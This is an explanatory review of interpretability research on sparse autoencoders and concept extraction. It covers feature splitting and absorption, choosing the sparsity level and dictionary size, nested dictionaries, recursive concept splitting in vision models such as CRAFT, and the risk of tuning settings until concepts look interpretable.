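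TopK autoencoders need no λ. BatchTopK, a variant, fixes only the average number of active entries per input across a batch, so a complicated input can use more entries than a simple one. In every version, L0 means the average number of active entries per input.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Five of them show the trend:

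| Dictionary entries | Active per token (L0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

In dictionaries with 3,072 or more entries, L0, the number of entries used to describe each token, stays at about 43, but the entries in larger dictionaries fit the token better. They may capture patterns that the small dictionary missed, or they may be narrower versions of entries it already had.

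### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrower entries in place of one entry in a smaller dictionary. The best-known example, which Leask and colleagues take from a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, involves base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The smaller dictionary had one entry for base64 text, while a larger one had three, one active on the letters, one on the digits, and one on stretches that encode ordinary ASCII text.

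Splitting may be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one entry for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. An analyst can easily recognise both and combine them if needed.

They also identified a more troublesome variant, feature absorption, in which a general entry remains but is inactive on some cases that a narrower entry covers instead. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one entry seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own entry. The vector for the "short" entry contained a small component in the "starts with S" direction. Setting this entry's coefficient to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but the effect disappeared when only the "starts with S" component was removed from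 the vector first. The model therefore represented "short" as starting with S, even though the entry that appeared to track this property was inactive on that word.

Analysts usually interpret an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. These inputs do not reveal absorption because they leave out the cases where the entry fails to activate. This matters most for monitoring, where an entry that seems to detect deception could be inactive on a kind of deception that has its own entry.

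Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, put the highest average rate at about 35% but note that the measurement depends on three hand-set thresholds and covers only first-letter concepts. The rate for other concepts could be quite different.

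### Why the sparsity penalty favours both

Suppose an activation has three numbers, standing for "dog", "husky" and "poodle". A husky is then (1, 1, 0) and a poodle (1, 0, 1). Assume the two breeds are equally common, there are no other dogs, and b and c are zero.

With one entry, the best direction is (2, 1, 1), which is active on every dog. With two, the dictionary can split this general entry into two breeds, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and rebuild every picture perfectly. With three, it could contain "dog", "husky" and "poodle" separately, as a person might prefer. This also rebuilds every picture, but each picture needs two active entries, with coefficients that add up to 2. With the two breed entries, each picture needs only one active entry, with a coefficient of 1.41 when the entries are scaled to length one. The penalty is therefore lower if the dictionary keeps the two breed entries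 and leaves the third unused.

Absorption occurs if some dogs belong to neither breed. Say that six dogs in ten are mongrels, (1, 0, 0), two are huskies and two are poodles:

| Dictionary | Active for a mongrel | Active for a husky | Average L0 | Average sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "dog" | "dog" and "husky" | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Absorbing | "dog" | "dog and husky" | 1.0 | 1.17 |

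Both dictionaries rebuild every picture perfectly, and the absorbing one has the lower penalty. Its "dog" entry still has the vector (1, 0, 0), but the encoder now computes the "dog" coefficient by subtracting the second and third numbers from the first, which gives 1 for a mongrel and 0 for a husky or poodle. An analyst who compared only the dictionary vectors would therefore see nothing wrong with "dog".

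Chanin and colleagues prove this for any such pair. If the general feature occurs alone with probability p and together with the narrow one with probability q, absorption reduces the average sum of coefficients from p + 2q to p + q. They don't fix the length of the entries, but with length one the sum still falls, to p + 1.41q. However, the proof compares only one family of solutions, as Shi and colleagues point out, and a solution outside it might be even better.

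Training on artificial data with four features gave the same result. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a narrow feature occurred only together with a more general one, the narrow feature's entry absorbed the general feature. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the narrow feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general entry's coefficient was 1.00 if the general feature was present alone but only 0.67 if both were present.

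TopK autoencoders also show absorption, although they have no penalty on the coefficients. If one entry can cover both "dog" and "husky", another of the k active entries is free to represent something else in the picture.

### Whether larger dictionaries approach the true features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might recover the network's "true features". Splitting is consistent with this, since the narrower entries could be the true features and splitting might stop once the dictionary reached them. Leask and colleagues tested the idea by asking whether the entries are canonical, meaning that the set is unique and complete and that no entry can be broken down further.

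To test completeness, they moved entries between autoencoders of different sizes, a method they call stitching. This works because a reconstruction is a sum with one term per entry, so adding an entry from another autoencoder adds a term. If adding an entry from the larger dictionary to the smaller one lowers the error, the entry contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the sum now counts it twice, so they call it a reconstruction entry.

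Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity instead. An entry counts as novel if its similarity to every entry of the smaller dictionary is below 0.7 for GPT-2 small or 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. They chose these cut-offs after checking how adding single entries changed the error. Reconstruction entries have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, not join them, so the researchers linked all pairs above the cut-off and swapped each connected group as a whole.

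Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the 768-entry dictionary. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel entries to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10%. Swapping the reconstruction entries almost always lowered L0, as expected if the replacements describe the same information with fewer active entries.

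These differences are probably not just due to random seeds. The team trained two autoencoders with 3,072 entries each, and 94% of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other above the 0.7 cut-off. Agreement was much lower in the vision study described earlier, so stability evidently depends on the setup.

Some reconstruction entries resembled several entries of the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations of those entries. For example, a small dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six entries, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one per combination, so that only one is active at a time.

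To look for such combinations, the team trained a second autoencoder to reconstruct the 49,152 dictionary vectors of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The second autoencoder had a dictionary of 2,304 "meta" entries and used about four of them at a time. The original entry for Albert Einstein broke down into meta entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E, and the one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and, more oddly, Californian cities.

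A language model given only the descriptions of an entry's components picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta entries also resembled the entries of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. The large dictionary therefore seems to consist partly of combinations of entries found in a small one.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain entries that can be broken down further. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task and leave open whether canonical units exist.

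There is strong evidence that the small dictionaries are incomplete, because adding entries directly reduced the error. The evidence that entries such as "Einstein" are combinations is weaker, because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the entry vectors. Much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from the sum of its parts is therefore missing. Shi and colleagues add that the second autoencoder rebuilds vectors without testing what the network does with them. The network might use "Einstein" as a single unit even though its vector overlaps with those for Germany and science. The study also covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Still, it shows that enlarging a dictionary changes the old entries as well as adding new ones, which undermines the hope that size alone will reveal the true features.

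### What an optimal dictionary has to look like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives splitting and absorption from the loss. He assumes that training has found the best possible coefficients, regardless of the encoder, and asks what the dictionary entries must then look like.

One of his conditions is easy to state for two entries, d and e, that are each inactive on some inputs. Let cos θ be the cosine between their vectors. Take only the inputs where d is inactive, and divide e's coefficient on each by e's average coefficient over all inputs. If the dictionary is optimal, then

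smallest value ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ largest value

Suppose d is "dog" and e is "husky", and "husky" is active only when "dog" is. Whenever "dog" is inactive, e's coefficient is zero, so the smallest and largest values are both zero. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means the two entries have the same vector, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both as separate entries.

The entries "dog and husky" and "dog and poodle" pass. Their cosine is 0.5, and when one is inactive, the other's coefficient ranges from zero to well above its average. In general, entries that are active on different inputs can coexist, but an entry cannot coexist with another if it is active only when the other is. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into entries that are active on different inputs.

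The splitting continues as the dictionary grows. If two entries are active for an input, a single entry pointing straight at that input can replace them with a smaller coefficient, as 1.41 replaced 2 in the toy example. With enough entries, an optimal dictionary can therefore give every input its own entry. It needs fewer if some inputs lie in the same direction from b, or so close to b that rebuilding them isn't worth the penalty. Real dictionaries have far fewer entries than inputs. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of fewer than 100,000 entries on 300 million tokens.

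Feature splitting is therefore not evidence that a network lacks hierarchies. Even if a network represented "dog" and "husky" separately, training would still produce a split dictionary, because splitting lowers the loss. Splitting also doesn't show that the network makes the finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with two true features, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. If "base64" splits into letters, digits and ASCII text, the analyst needs other evidence, such as an intervention on each entry, to find out whether the network treats them differently.

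The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and real encoders may not find the best coefficients. Even so, Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of entries in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. He did find violations when he ran the same autoencoder on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code, none of which resembled its training data. An analyst can use this as a quick check. If many entries are active only alongside others, the dictionary probably doesn't fit her data.

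### When the sparsity level is wrong

A lower L0 gives simpler explanations and a higher one gives more accurate reconstructions, so researchers often choose the value by preference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong L0 can also corrupt the dictionary entries.

To see why, suppose stripes are (1, 0) and grass is (0, 1). Most inputs contain neither, and among the rest, stripes alone, grass alone and both together are equally common. If only one entry can be active at a time, the correct dictionary reconstructs stripes alone and grass alone perfectly but has a squared error of 1 when both are present. Replacing the grass entry with one in the direction (1, 2) gives an error of 0.2 for grass alone and 0.2 for both together. The total error across the three cases falls from 1 to 0.4, although the new entry mixes grass with stripes.

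The same thing happened in the team's larger experiment. They created artificial data from 50 features, with 11 present on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At an L0 of 5, training produced mixed entries with an error of 2.73, lower than the correct dictionary's error of 4.88 at the same L0. They also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, so training moves away from it even when it starts there.

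Features that tend not to occur together also get mixed, with a negative sign. For example, an entry for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Steering a model with this entry would push it away from Harry Potter as well as towards French poetry.

An L0 of 18 was too high and also produced mixed entries, but many others remained correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every entry. Training that started with L0 too high still recovered the features after L0 was lowered to 11, but training that started too low did not recover them after L0 was raised. When the right L0 is uncertain, it is therefore safer to err on the high side.

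In a real network, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between all pairs of entries, reasoning that entries contaminated with the same features resemble each other. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Performance on more than 100 tests of whether a few entries can detect a known property also peaked near that L0. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

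The measure is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one, since the curve for one layer of Gemma was almost flat over a wide range. There may not be a single best value, because at an L0 of 750 some entries seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. In the earlier study of first letters, the cleanest entries in Gemma 2 2B appeared at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. That study used a different kind of autoencoder and one narrow task, but the gap between 25 and 200 is a good reason not to use either as a default.

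### Training several dictionary sizes at once

Training small and large dictionaries together could keep both the general concepts that large ones lose and the specific concepts that small ones lack. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) does this with dictionaries nested like Russian dolls. The paper's main autoencoder has 65,536 dictionary entries. During training, it reconstructs each activation five times, using the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 entries, and then all of them. The loss adds up the five errors.

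In the dog example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only "dog". If "dog" is inactive on huskies, that dictionary rebuilds nothing for the husky (1, 1, 0), and the squared error is 2. If "dog" is active, the error is 1. Absorption now increases the error because the smallest dictionary lacks the narrow entry that would take over from "dog".

The team compared this design with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder of the same size on Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40:

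| Measure | Nested | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Entries needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variation in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, the nested design improved or stayed level on almost all measures, while the alternatives often got worse. The nested design took about 50% longer to train. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, as expected, because splitting and absorption are ways of reducing the loss.

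An analyst who uses nested dictionaries still has to choose how many to use and how large to make them. Using three instead of five improved reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the entries harder to interpret.

The nested design also assumes that the data are hierarchical. Shi and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with no hierarchy, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the true directions and a nested one recovered 0.03%. Language surely has more hierarchical structure than those data, but a general entry in a nested dictionary is still partly a product of the training method. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful entries will reappear in another training run or at a different L0.

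### Rules for choosing the size and the sparsity

The most common approach is to plot reconstruction error against L0 for several autoencoders and prefer those with less error at the same L0. When L0 is below its true value, this comparison favours the wrong dictionary, as the errors of 2.73 and 4.88 show. The plot can show how much reconstruction accuracy is lost at a given L0, but not whether the dictionary entries are correct.

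Plotting error against dictionary size may not reveal an elbow either. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote a fitted formula for the share of variation left unexplained:

0.186 + 2.708 × k^(−0.317)

This gives an unexplained share of 31% for 16,384 entries, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for 1,048,576. The gains shrink smoothly, so the analyst has to decide when they are too small to matter. The constant suggests that about 19% would remain unexplained however large the dictionary, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes anyone measured.

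Description length is a principled way to penalize dictionary size. It is the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else using the dictionary. In a simple version with k dictionary entries, each active entry takes log₂ k bits to identify and, say, 8 bits for its coefficient. With 16,384 entries and an L0 of 40, an activation takes 40 × (14 + 8) = 880 bits. With 65,536 entries, each active entry takes 24 bits, so the larger dictionary is worthwhile only if L0 falls below about 37. Sending the dictionary itself also takes bits, which rules out the extreme of one entry per input. The sparsity penalty doesn't penalize dictionary size, so description length should limit splitting better.

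Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed this criterion for sparse autoencoders in 2024. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it can compare only autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error, since otherwise an autoencoder could use fewer bits by reconstructing the activations badly. At a fixed dictionary size, changing L0 also changes the error, so an analyst can't use the criterion to choose L0. She could add the bits needed to send the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, but she would then have to decide how precisely to send it.

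The remaining option is to try several sizes on the intended task, as Leask and colleagues recommend. In their tests, the best size for detecting a property such as a review's sentiment with a single entry differed between data sets. Larger dictionaries were generally worse for erasing one concept without affecting others by removing entries, though not at every step up in size. Testing on the task can also reveal differences that don't show up on general measures. In a study of networks that play board games, dictionaries with 8,192 entries captured the state of the board better than those with 4,096, although the two looked the same on measures that didn't use the board.

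Some task scores are too noisy to compare dictionaries reliably. Shi and colleagues describe an audit that repeatedly evaluated the same dictionary with different random seeds. Detection scores varied by as little as 0.2%, but one score for concept removal varied by 23%. By the audit's standard, two dictionaries evaluated once each would have to differ by about 90% on that score for the difference to be reliable.

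Choosing settings by task performance also requires known answers, which are missing when the aim is to find concepts that nobody has listed. In that case, the analyst can use the similarity between dictionary entries to rule out an L0 that is too low, and compare at least two dictionary sizes to see which concepts split or disappear.

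## Splitting concepts recursively and deciding when to stop

Raising the number of concepts to break up one broad concept usually changes the others. The analyst can instead keep the dictionary and rerun the extraction on only the inputs that contain the broad concept. The recursion depth is the number of times she repeats this. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), the method by Fel, Picard and colleagues, splits concepts this way. It outperformed ACE in tests of how well people predict a network's behavior.

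### How CRAFT splits a concept

CRAFT explains one class of an image classifier at a time:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut random crops from these images and enlarge them to the network's input size.
3. Run the crops through the network to a late layer, average each crop's activations over all positions, and extract concepts with NMF.
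4. Choose a concept and keep the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it.
5. Run these crops to an earlier layer and apply NMF again. The new concepts are the sub-concepts.

The analyst can repeat the last two steps on any sub-concept, moving to an earlier layer for each split because neural collapse may have merged the patterns at the later one.

Every split requires choosing which earlier layer to use, how many sub-concepts to request, and how strongly a crop must show the concept to be included. Fel, Picard and colleagues fix the cut-off at 10% and use 25 concepts in all their experiments, but give no rule for choosing the earlier layer. The analyst also has to choose which concepts to split. Splitting each of the 25 concepts into 25 would give 625 sub-concepts, and splitting those the same way would give 15,625.

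CRAFT's cut-off keeps the same share of crops no matter how common the concept is. Out of 10,000 crops, for example, it keeps 1,000. If 5,000 show stripes, it keeps only those with the strongest stripes, perhaps close-ups of zebras, and misses any sub-concept that occurs only in faint or distant stripes. If only 200 show stripes, up to 800 of the selected crops may have small coefficients that mean little.

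The new factorisation also covers everything in the selected crops, not just the part that belongs to the parent concept. If many striped crops also show grass, like the one of the zebra's leg in the meadow, "grass" may appear as a sub-concept of "stripes". Kowal and colleagues point out that CRAFT doesn't measure how much a sub-concept contributes to its parent. Such a measure could reveal these cases. Parents can also share crops, so the same sub-concept may appear under several of them. With 25 concepts and 1,000 crops for each, the average crop belongs to 2.5 concepts.

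### How quickly the data run out

Each split discards 90% of the crops, so 10,000 crops shrink to 1,000 after one split and 100 after two. The table shows the effect on NMF if the analyst requests 25 concepts each time and moves back one stage of ResNet50 per split. The last column gives the number of values NMF must estimate divided by the number of values in the data.

| Step | Crops | Crops per concept | Length of activation | Estimated values as a share of the data |
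|---|---|---|---|---|
| First extraction | 10,000 | 400 | 2,048 | 1.5% |
| After one split | 1,000 | 40 | 1,024 | 4.9% |
| After two splits | 100 | 4 | 512 | 30% |

After two splits, NMF has almost one adjustable number for every three values it fits, so it can easily fit accidental features of individual photographs. Requesting fewer sub-concepts would help. Keeping 1,000 crops for the second split would require 100,000 at the start, and extra crops from the same photographs help less than new photographs because they overlap. The 100 crops that remain might come from only a handful of images. Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that scarce data can make the concepts worse, even before any splitting.

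### What the human tests show

CRAFT tested sub-concepts on 73 volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. In an intruder test, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Each person did 15 trials with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. In another test, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts and chose which of the two groups suited it better.

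| Result | Experts (36) | Lay participants (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.8% (p = 0.18) | 67.0% (p = 0.043) |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 75.0% (p < 0.001) |

Across all participants, splitting concepts into sub-concepts raised accuracy at finding the intruder from 65.6% to 70.9%, which is less than one more correct answer per person in 15 trials. Guessing would give 20%, so both concepts and sub-concepts are fairly coherent. The improvement was similar in size in the two groups but statistically significant only for lay participants. The preference for sub-concepts was much clearer than the improvement in accuracy.

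A sub-concept is by construction a narrower set than its parent, so its members look more alike whether or not the network represents it separately. Suppose 1,000 crops of sky differ only in brightness and are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no natural groups. Two random crops differ by 33 on average, while two from the brightest tenth differ by only 3.3. People would still easily spot a darker crop placed among the brightest tenth, and they would say that a bright crop fits better there than in the whole set.

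The intruder result could be more impressive than it seems. In sub-concept trials, the intruder may have come from the parent concept, as the description of the experiment leaves this open. It would then have resembled the other crops more closely, making the task harder.

A useful control would be a group of crops that is equally narrow but chosen without looking for concepts. For example, the researchers could pick a random direction at the earlier layer and keep the crops that lie furthest along it, or group the parent's crops by average colour. If people found intruders as often in these groups as in the sub-concepts, the improvement would be due to narrowness alone. A random tenth of the parent's crops would be too weak a control, because it would be about as varied as the parent. Splitting the concept at the original late layer as well would show whether moving to an earlier one helps.

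Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, did include controls in a study of sub-concepts. Their method needs a network trained with labels for broad concepts. It then trains sparse autoencoders on the network's vectors for each broad concept, separately for inputs where the concept is present and absent, and treats the dictionary entries as sub-concepts. For ImageNet, they named the sub-concepts automatically and asked 20 people to judge them:

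| Question | Discovered sub-concepts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sub-concept an example of its parent, or the same thing? | 67.9% yes | 4.0% yes (random words) |
| Does the image show the named sub-concept? | 54.8% yes | 0.9% yes (random images) |

These results are clearly better than chance, but the controls don't account for how narrow the sub-concepts are. A random word is rarely an example of "dog", but a breed name chosen from almost any group of dog pictures would be. Comparing the discovered sub-concepts with other equally narrow groups under the same parent would test the split itself.

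On five other datasets, the team matched sub-concepts to known labels withheld during training. Average scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A control network with the same structure but no sub-concept labels scored 0.73 to 0.88. The difference supports the method, but much of the score evidently comes from choosing the best match for each known label. The evaluation also leaves out sub-concepts that did not match any known label well.

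### The analyst as the stopping rule

The recursive procedure from Fel, Picard and colleagues splits concepts that are "difficult to understand" but includes no measure of difficulty. Although they describe it as automatic, in practice the analyst decides what to split and stops when the results make sense to her. An analyst who knows birds well might stop at "primary feathers", while another might split that concept again.

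This rule may also stop too early. An analyst who recognises a concept as "wheel" has no reason to split it, even if the network separates car wheels from bicycle wheels. Difficulty is a reasonable guide if the aim is an explanation that a particular reader can follow, but it doesn't show whether the network makes finer distinctions.

### Segmenting images from the top down

The Visual Concept Connectomes of Kowal and colleagues also work from late layers to early ones, but they split pieces of images instead of concepts. At the deepest chosen layer, the method clusters the positions in one image's activation grid, which might separate a bird from its background. It then enlarges each segment's outline to fit the finer grid of the next earlier chosen layer, and clusters only the positions inside that outline. The bird might divide into head and wing, but no new segment can cross the border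 between bird and background. The method repeats this until it reaches the earliest chosen layer.

The silhouette score sets the number of pieces separately for every segment of every image. Kowal and colleagues then gather the segments from all 50 images and extract each layer's concepts independently. Earlier layers therefore have more segments to work with, so the data don't run out as they do in CRAFT. But a mistake at the deepest layer restricts every earlier one. If a border drawn there runs through the bird's wing, no segment at an earlier layer can contain the whole wing.

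The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so it can't show that a segment should stay whole. In ResNet50, the average segment size roughly halves from the deepest stage to the one before it, and halves again at the stage before that. This suggests that segments were usually split in two, the fewest pieces the score allows. The pattern is less regular in other networks. Kowal and colleagues accept that another rule could produce different segments and concepts, but they found that the silhouette consistently gave meaningful segments.

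Splitting stops when the analyst's list of layers runs out, so the choice of layers also sets the depth. Analysing one class takes 15 minutes with four layers and 36 hours with every layer, which is 144 times as long for only about three to four times as many layers. Part of the reason is probably the number of links between concepts at neighbouring layers, each of which the method tests against 20 sets of random images. Analysing all 1,000 ImageNet classes on one graphics card would take about ten days with four layers and about four years with every layer.

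### Trees built from the bottom up

Agglomerative clustering builds a hierarchy by merging instead of splitting. It starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. Cutting the resulting tree at a chosen height gives a set of concepts. The analyst doesn't need to run a new extraction for each level, and the levels are always nested.

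The analyst still has to decide where to cut the tree. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clusters the inputs that most strongly activate a single neuron into a tree. For one neuron, cutting the tree at a height of 15 gives three clusters, while any height from about 16 to 28 gives two. The wide range is some evidence for two clusters, because moderate changes in height don't alter the result. But the paper describes the height as a control for how fine-grained the concepts should be, which leaves the choice to the analyst.

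Early merges are also permanent, so the tree can miss the best clusters at some levels, as in the earlier example of four points on a line. Clustering large datasets this way is slow too. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2024) notes that running time typically grows with the cube of the number of points, so ten times as many crops would take a thousand times as long.

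Large trees need pruning to be readable. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) found thousands of clusters in a network's representations of voices and drew only those with more than 800 recordings. The largest cluster first split into male and female speakers. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), trees from vision networks mostly separated animals from vehicles, but many branches mixed categories. A branch therefore may not match a concept that a person would name.

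Some trees start from classes instead of activations. Schwalbe describes Neural-Backed Decision Trees, which cluster the weight vectors that a classifier uses for its classes. They can group dogs and cats under a broader concept, but they can't split "dog" into parts because the classes are the smallest units. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) builds similar trees. For comparisons with other models, it prunes them at a threshold between 0.6 and 0.98, set for each dataset so that the tree has exactly four internal nodes and at most four levels. Fixing the tree's size in advance helps make the comparison fair, but the resulting depth doesn't show how many levels the data contain.

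The paper also builds trees from random vectors, which illustrates that agglomerative clustering always returns a tree, even when the data has no hierarchy.

### Hierarchies inside sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can learn several levels of concepts during training, so the analyst doesn't have to split them afterwards. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) attaches a small autoencoder to each general dictionary entry and runs it only when that entry is active, so entries for dog breeds, for example, can be active only if "dog" is. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, use a similar design to find sub-concepts such as "apple" and, below them, "red apple". On artificial kitchen scenes with known varieties of each ingredient, the matched concepts scored about 0.80 at the upper level and 0.79 at the lower one.

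The method could keep splitting concepts to any depth, but the team stopped at two discovered levels "to make evaluation more straightforward". Their kitchen scenes contained two levels, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing hierarchy. It doesn't show whether the method would also find a hierarchy in data that has none.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of sparse autoencoder on image data. One test was whether a child concept was more specific than its parent, meaning that the images activating it were more alike. The design with a separate autoencoder under each general concept always produced a tree of 361 parents with 16 children each, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. This design was inspired by how language models represent categories,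 so it may do better on text.

Most of the other autoencoders gave trees with only two meaningful levels. The exception was a nested design that varies the number of active entries instead of the dictionary size. About a third of the entries in its tree were at the third level or deeper. Specificity differed clearly between the first two levels but little below them. An analyst who kept going down this tree would find concepts that often occur together, but would have less and less reason to call one a kind of the other.

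Grandien and colleagues inferred most of these trees from which entries were active together, a method that can link unrelated concepts. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language model, where one entry responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By the usual test, it was the parent of an entry that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words too. An entry active on a fifth of all tokens can similarly be mistaken for the parent of almost any other entry.

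Their solution adds a condition on the vectors. They train a linear classifier to detect when the child is active, and take its direction, d\*, as the child's true direction. If p and c are the dictionary vectors of the parent and child, the score is

min(d\* · c, d\* · p)

The score is high only if both vectors help represent the child. The time entry points in a different direction from the political words, so the pair fails. In CRAFT, parent and sub-concept come from different layers, so the analyst can't compare their vectors directly. She could instead use Kowal and colleagues' score for links between layers, and drop a sub-concept such as "grass" if it doesn't move crops towards "stripes".

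### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to require a minimum number of crops in each sub-concept. If the minimum is 40, the number ACE keeps per cluster, then 1,000 crops allow at most 25 separate sub-concepts and 100 crops allow two. Counting different photographs instead of crops would make the rule stricter and safer. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which repeatedly splits training data into easier and harder examples, merges any hard group that is too small back into its easier sibling. This rule prevents splits that the data can't support, but with enough data it would let splitting continue indefinitely.

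The same paper also stops when a deeper tree lowers accuracy on the worst-performing group of held-out examples by more than a small tolerance. It uses the second-level groups for this measurement even when the tree is deeper, because deeper groups would be too small for reliable estimates. *A Data-Informed Variational Clustering Framework for Noisy High-Dimensional Data* (2026) instead splits the worst-fitting cluster only if its misfit exceeds a threshold. Both rules are more explicit than the analyst's judgement, but each needs a tolerance or threshold, and the second may split a cluster that fits badly only because it is noisy.

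Stability is a stronger requirement. The analyst divides the photographs into two halves, splits the concept separately in each, and stops if the halves don't produce the same sub-concepts. She should repeat the whole extraction from the first level, because errors accumulate. If 90% of concepts reappear at each level whenever their parents do, only 73% of those at the third level will reappear. A concept can fail this test even if it has sub-concepts, since 50 crops may be too few to find them. It can also pass when the split is arbitrary. The evenly spread crops of sky would divide into a darker and a brighter half every time, although no natural boundary separates them.

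Testing each split against random ones addresses this problem. The analyst divides the parent's crops many times along random directions at the earlier layer, keeping the same group sizes as the real split, and scores every split for coherence on held-out crops. She accepts the real split only if it scores higher than, say, 95% of the random ones. Assigning crops to groups by chance would again be too easy to beat, because any method that groups similar crops would do better. The threshold also has to become stricter as the tree grows, because at 95% about 1 of 25 meaningless splits would pass by chance, and about 31 of 625.

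The gain in completeness is more relevant for explaining decisions. To measure it, the analyst rebuilds the crops' activations at the earlier layer, first from a single vector for the parent and then from the sub-concepts, and checks how much more of the network's output the sub-concepts preserve. Adding vectors nearly always preserves more of the output, so this gain also needs to be compared with the gain from random splits. If the parent alone preserves 80% of the output, three sub-concepts preserve 90%, and three groups from a random split preserve 88%, then only 2 of the 10 percentage points gained are due to these particular sub-concepts.

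Judging a split by completeness can mean rejecting a distinction that the network makes. For example, GoogLeNet has separate concepts for blue jays and other jays, but both support the class "jay", so splitting the broader jay concept may hardly improve the reconstruction of the class score. An analyst explaining why the network predicted "jay" could stop at the broader concept, while one studying which birds the network tells apart should keep the split if it is stable and beats random splits.

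## The risk of adjusting settings until concepts look interpretable

Analysts often choose a configuration because its concepts make sense to them. ACE uses the clustering method that gave the best results, and users of CRAFT stop splitting a concept once they understand it. Each decision is reasonable, but a series of them can amount to searching through many configurations for the one that looks best.

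### How an honest search can mislead

Suppose an analyst wants to know what a network uses to recognise huskies. Her first extraction returns ten concepts, and she can name three. She suspects that neural collapse has merged the others, so she moves to an earlier layer. Now she can name five, but two look like duplicates, so she reduces the number of concepts. One of the remaining concepts is a jumble, so she splits it. Eventually she can name nearly all of them, including "snow in the background". She reports this configuration and gives a good reason for each setting.

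An analyst who picks settings because the concepts look interpretable could have justified other settings equally well if those had looked better. She could defend an early layer because it preserves detail, or a late layer because it is closer to the model's decision. She could also defend a small number of concepts (k) because it avoids duplicates, or a large k because it avoids blending distinct concepts. This freedom to choose among many defensible configurations after seeing their results is called analyst flexibility.

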